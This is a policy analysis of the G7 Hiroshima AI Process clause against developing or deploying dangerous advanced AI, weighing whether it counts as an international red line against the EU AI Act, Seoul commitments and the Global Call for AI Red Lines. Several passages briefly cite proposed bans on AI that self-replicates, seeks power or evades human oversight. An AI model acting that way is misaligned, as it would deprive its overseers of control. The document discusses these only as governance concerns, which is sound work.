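Supporters of the framework argue that it builds trust and spreads good practice. The OECD (2026) calls it the only global framework for companies to report on their efforts to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Business customers can use the reports to judge suppliers, and smaller developers can learn how larger ones organize their testing.

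In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework: feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, many participating companies also stress that preparing the report helps them internally by bringing different departments together. Bogen and colleagues likewise found that the exercise can help an organization find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. This could matter for the clause, because a company that has never decided who may cancel a release might notice the problem when it has to write an answer.

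Critics do not deny these benefits, but they object that readers cannot tell a careful company from one that just writes a good report. Bogen and colleagues found that foundation model developers under intense public scrutiny may provide less detail than they could and point instead to documents written for other purposes. A company with strong practices then gains little from reporting, because outsiders cannot see that it is better than its competitors. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report in the first round.

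Comparison is the easier problem to fix, and version 2.0 partly fixes it. If every company chooses from the same list of tests, a reader can see which companies use outside testers. But the answers are less detailed, because a ticked box for "Internal red teaming" doesn't show whether the testers spent an afternoon or six months on the model. The OECD also added the question about who has authority over deployment, which the Brookings review had recommended covering.

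Verification has hardly changed. The Brookings review recommended that organizations disclose whether independent auditors had examined any part of a report, and what the auditors found. The OECD still does not review the reports' content. Companies may also resist stronger scrutiny. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organizations heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

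Unverified reports on most of the Code can still be useful, since a description of a good testing method may help others even if the company that wrote it applies the method badly. But this clause concerns what a company refrains from doing. Outsiders rarely learn of a model that a company abandoned, and they cannot tell from a company's description of its policy whether it has ever followed that policy when doing so was expensive.

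### What governments have done with the clause

Japan's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses leave out the clause. They allow for a decision not to develop a system but do not specify when that decision is necessary.

The European Union and California have passed binding laws, and companies feature these laws prominently in their accounts of how they manage risk. Hersey notes the emphasis on EU legislation in the first 20 reports. Anthropic keeps its framework for complying with California's SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy, which can go further than the law. The OECD warns participants that taking part in the Reporting Framework does not satisfy any of these legal duties.

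Legal scholars have paid more attention to the Code of Conduct as a whole than to the clause in its preamble. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) treats the Code as the flagship document of the process and a step towards a common framework for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The OECD also monitors the Code rather than the Guiding Principles. A government or critic invoking the clause against a company is therefore more likely to cite the Code's version, which contains the word "promote".

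The G7's own follow-up has concentrated on reporting and on recruiting supporters. The 2024 overview of the pilot does not mention the clause, and neither did the digital ministers in Paris in May 2026. These omissions don't mean much, since an overview of a pilot need not quote a preamble, and the ministers did not withdraw the clause by leaving it out.

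## Is the clause an international red line?

The clause is at most a partial red line, as campaigners for red lines define the term. It is worded as a ban and the G7 governments back it, but it is too broad to test and nobody enforces it.

### What counts as a red line

"Red line" has no settled legal meaning. The most developed definition comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign calls on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and its signatories include 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners. It defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", and adds that states have to agree on them internationally. *AI governance through global red lines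 can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD.AI website that supports the campaign, gives almost the same definition with the word "non-negotiable". The post has a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

Both texts separate red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI, such as deploying it for mass surveillance, even if a system is capable of it. A red line on behaviour restricts the system itself, which must, for example, refuse to help build a biological weapon no matter who asks. The clause doesn't fully fit either category because it is about how organizations build and release AI. It resembles a red line on use if it is read as a rule about conduct, and a red line on behaviour if it is read as a rule about systems.

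The definition gives three tests: the rule must be a specific prohibition, it must have no exceptions, and states must have agreed to it. The campaign also wants red lines to be "verifiable" and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms", which adds two more: someone must be able to check compliance, and a breach must have consequences.

### How the clause does on the five tests

The clause is a prohibition but not a specific one. According to the OECD.AI post, a red line has to be precise enough to test whether a system will cross it. Policymakers can start by describing behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area. The post gives self-replication as a fairly easy case, because it involves identifiable actions, and "power-seeking" as a hard one, because even a persuasive answer might count. "Undermine democratic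 values" is at least as hard to define. It could cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date or a tool that writes campaign leaflets, and the G7 gave no examples of what it does or doesn't cover. "Facilitate terrorism" is the phrase in the clause that comes closest to being precise enough to test.

One of the Global Call's sample red lines is more specific than the clause. It would ban the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Under this rule, as under the conduct reading of the clause, the company may not release the flaw-finding model to everyone but may give it to vetted defenders. Unlike the clause, the rule would give testers something to measure, since they could compare how quickly the model finds flaws with how quickly defenders repair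 them.

The clause narrowly passes the test on exceptions. The G7 made no exemption for national security, research or commercial benefit. The word "substantial" limits which risks the clause covers, but a limit on scope is different from an exception, and the campaign's own examples have limits too, such as a ban on self-replication "without explicit human authorization". However, each company decides for itself which risks are substantial, so it can exempt itself by deciding that a risk is not.

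Few states have agreed to the clause. The G7 leaders and the EU welcomed the documents that contain it. The Friends Group is much larger, but its members support only the spirit of the process, and China is not among them. The Global Call's ultimate goal is a "universally adopted" framework, although it allows for starting with a smaller coalition.

The clause fails the verification test because the OECD neither asks about it nor checks what companies report. The World Economic Forum (2025) has published a stricter standard, under which a useful red line should require more of developers than simple output filters, including system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing. The OECD.AI post would put the burden of proof on developers, just as a nuclear plant operator must show an extremely low chance of failure before switching the plant on. Even a well-written rule would fail by that standard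 today because, as the post concedes, the makers of many current language models probably could not provide such proof.

The clause also fails the last test, since the nearest thing to a penalty is removal from the OECD's list.

International relations scholars use a finer scale for how law-like a rule is. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues separate three qualities, each of which can be high or low regardless of the other two:

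- **Obligation** is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. The clause scores low, with "should" as its verb and "voluntary guidance" as the Code of Conduct's description of itself.
- **Precision** is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. The clause again scores low, although the list of risks in Action 1 helps a little.
- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties have given to others to interpret and apply a rule or to settle disputes about it. The clause scores just above zero, because the OECD runs the questionnaire but has no power to interpret the clause.

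A rule that scores low on all three can still be useful. Governments often choose soft law because they can agree on it faster, and it can change what people expect of one another.

### How others have read the clause

The OECD.AI post comes closest to calling the clause a red line. In a list headed "Multilateral red lines", it paraphrases the clause as a call on organizations not to build or release AI systems that damage democratic values, harm individuals, or help terrorists or criminals. The paraphrase drops the words "in ways that", so the clause seems to forbid systems rather than conduct. It also omits the substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, the part most relevant to the dangers that worry the campaign. Even so, the post describes the Hiroshima Process only as reinforcing "the need for specific prohibitions", a weaker claim than the heading suggests.

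*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) quotes the clause in full and discusses it alongside bans in the EU's AI Act and a UN resolution as part of a growing consensus that governments should prohibit some AI systems. Randolph and Rotenberg both work at CAIDP. In June 2025 CAIDP praised the process as "critical progress" but told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal clarity. It asked the leaders to set "clear red lines" against AI that violates human rights. This suggests CAIDP did not think the clause had already set such red lines, though that is an inference, because CAIDP did not mention the clause. The G7 drafters had removed a reference to human rights violations from the front of the clause in October 2023.

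AGORA's summary describes the G7 Code as "voluntary guidance" that "prohibits" harmful applications. These descriptions are hard to reconcile if a prohibition has to be binding, but AGORA's editors may have meant only that the clause is worded as a ban.

The Global Call lists red lines that already exist, and the clause is not among them. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that the campaigners consider the clause too weak, since the list only gives examples and includes an American plan to build up AI testing, which doesn't prohibit anything. They may have overlooked the clause, which is a sentence in a preamble.

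Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) also leave the clause out of *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They count the Code among the three most significant government initiatives on these risks and call it a possible baseline for international best practice. They reproduce the headings of its eleven actions but not its preamble. They therefore seem to see the Code as a list of good practices rather than a ban. They also find its recommendations "very general", with little guidance on which risks to put first or how to assess them.

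### The arguments on each side

One argument for calling the clause a red line is that heads of government rarely describe a way of developing a technology as "not acceptable" when they also want to promote that technology. Another is that the clause covers development, whereas most bans on AI cover only its sale or use. A third is that important norms often begin as soft law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, but states later wrote much of it into treaties.

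Something similar may have begun with AI. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The G7 clause, issued less than seven months earlier, also uses the phrase "develop or deploy". But the phrase is an ordinary one, and there is no direct evidence that the Seoul drafters took it from the G7.

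Sceptics can answer that plenty of soft law never becomes binding. The Global Call cites the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning as a crucial norm, yet that declaration passed on a divided vote and never led to a treaty. Norms tend to grow stronger when governments keep returning to them, and the G7 has hardly returned to the clause. It left the sentence out of the December 2023 principles, and the digital ministers did not repeat it in 2026.

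Sceptics first object that the wording is vague. Any company can accept a rule against "substantial risks" without changing what it does, because it can always say that its risks are smaller. Those who consider the clause a red line reply that regulators use equally vague words all the time. Randolph and Rotenberg give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned powdered medical gloves because they posed an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury".

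On balance, the gloves example supports the sceptics. The word "substantial" was enough for a ban because an agency had the power to examine a particular product, decide that its risk was substantial and take it off the market. Nobody has that power under the clause. This is therefore a bigger weakness than the vague wording, since a body with that power could make the wording more precise case by case.

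Sceptics also object that seven countries and the EU cannot set a red line for the world. Supporters can point to a US-sponsored resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Randolph and Rotenberg report that it calls on all member states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Broad bans of this kind evidently have support far beyond the G7. But the resolution is no more precise than the clause, and the passage Randolph and Rotenberg quote is about using AI, not developing it.

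The sceptics have the better case if "red line" means a limit that a company can be caught crossing. The clause does count as a red line in a looser sense, because it is a public statement by governments that some ways of building AI are unacceptable.

### Four other instruments

The looser sense is common. Campaigners and journalists have called at least four other instruments "red lines", from company pledges to a law with heavy fines.

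| Instrument | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima clause (2023) | Developing or deploying advanced AI in ways that cause any of five harms | Nobody legally | Nobody | No set penalty |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Developing or deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep severe risks below the company's thresholds | Nobody legally; 16 companies signed at first, 20 by 2025 | The companies, which publish their frameworks and share more with governments | No set penalty |
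| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Nobody legally; all 193 member states adopted it | Governments report to UNESCO on their own progress | No penalty |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Nothing outright; each state has to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban | States that ratify it | National oversight bodies and a conference of member states | The state breaks a treaty; penalties for companies depend on national law |
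| Article 5 of the EU AI Act (2024) | Listed practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | National authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Seoul commitments most closely resemble the clause. Each company has to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them, and to give examples. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text requires companies to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas the G7 left open whether to judge risk before or after them. It also requires that somebody be able to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. The weakness is that the companies set the thresholds, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw-finding model and both honour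 the commitments. One signatory, Zhipu, is Chinese, which gives the pledge a reach that the G7 documents lack.

Governments were supposed to help with the thresholds. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify severe-risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They named two sources of severe risk: AI that meaningfully helps non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. The ministers had agreed only to look for red lines, although Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* presented this as a decision to set them. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds,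 and the Global Call was still asking governments to create them afterwards.

UNESCO's recommendation is no more binding than the clause, but it is much easier to apply because it names two practices. It is usually clear whether a government gives its citizens a social score, though some schemes are borderline.

Unlike the Hiroshima Process clause, the Council of Europe's convention is binding, but its provision on bans is weaker. Randolph and Rotenberg describe it as urging countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans, so a state could consider the question, decide against any ban and still comply. The OECD.AI post is less accurate when it says the convention includes a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

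Article 5 is the only one of the five that clearly passes the tests of specificity, verification and consequences. Its bans, which have applied since February 2025, also cover emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. But it has exceptions, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public for certain serious purposes, so even the strictest of these instruments is not "non-negotiable" throughout. Article 5 is also regional law, though it applies to foreign companies that do business in the EU.

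Article 5 would not stop anyone from releasing the flaw-finding model, because finding software flaws is not on its list of prohibited practices. The Act imposes separate duties to assess and reduce risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The clause is the broadest of the five rules but has almost no means of enforcement, while Article 5 carries real penalties but covers only a few practices, most of them unrelated to the dangers of the most advanced models.

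### The attempt to agree on red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call suggested that governments could endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and refine them at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. By December, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open talks on a treaty. The campaign suggested that this group might include countries in the Hiroshima Process, but it did not suggest using the clause as the starting text.

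The campaigners report that six workshops in five countries each arrived at the same six areas for bans: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Scientists had already gone further on loss of control. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which leading researchers from China and Western countries issued in 2024, rules out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

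Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed red lines for AI at a closed meeting in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records broad agreement among them that a treaty was less realistic than gradual steps, such as writing red lines into public procurement rules and regulations for particular industries. Many participants also warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification, and the Hiroshima Process clause is a fair example of that risk.

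Before the Geneva meeting, the digital rights group Global Partners Digital (2026) urged governments to converge on "enforceable AI red lines". It argued that these would create no new obligations because they would only apply existing human rights law to AI. That argument works well for mass surveillance but less well for self-replicating models, which human rights law doesn't mention. The meeting appears to have produced no agreed list of red lines.

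The latest proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. A 2027 deal would come after the Global Call's deadline, which suggests that the British government does not expect a wider agreement before then.

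The proposed "Manchester Compact" would have countries call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Code of Conduct already asks developers to share incident information and use independent external testing, so the compact would add more if governments made these steps compulsory. The principle that "humans must always retain control" is about as broad as the clause and may be even harder to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times.

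A G20 compact would have wider backing than the clause, because the G20 includes China, India and Brazil, but it would also be harder to negotiate. The G7 members are allies and did not have to persuade China, yet they took five months after the Hiroshima summit to agree on the clause. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Those two governments have agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and the Global Call notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit.
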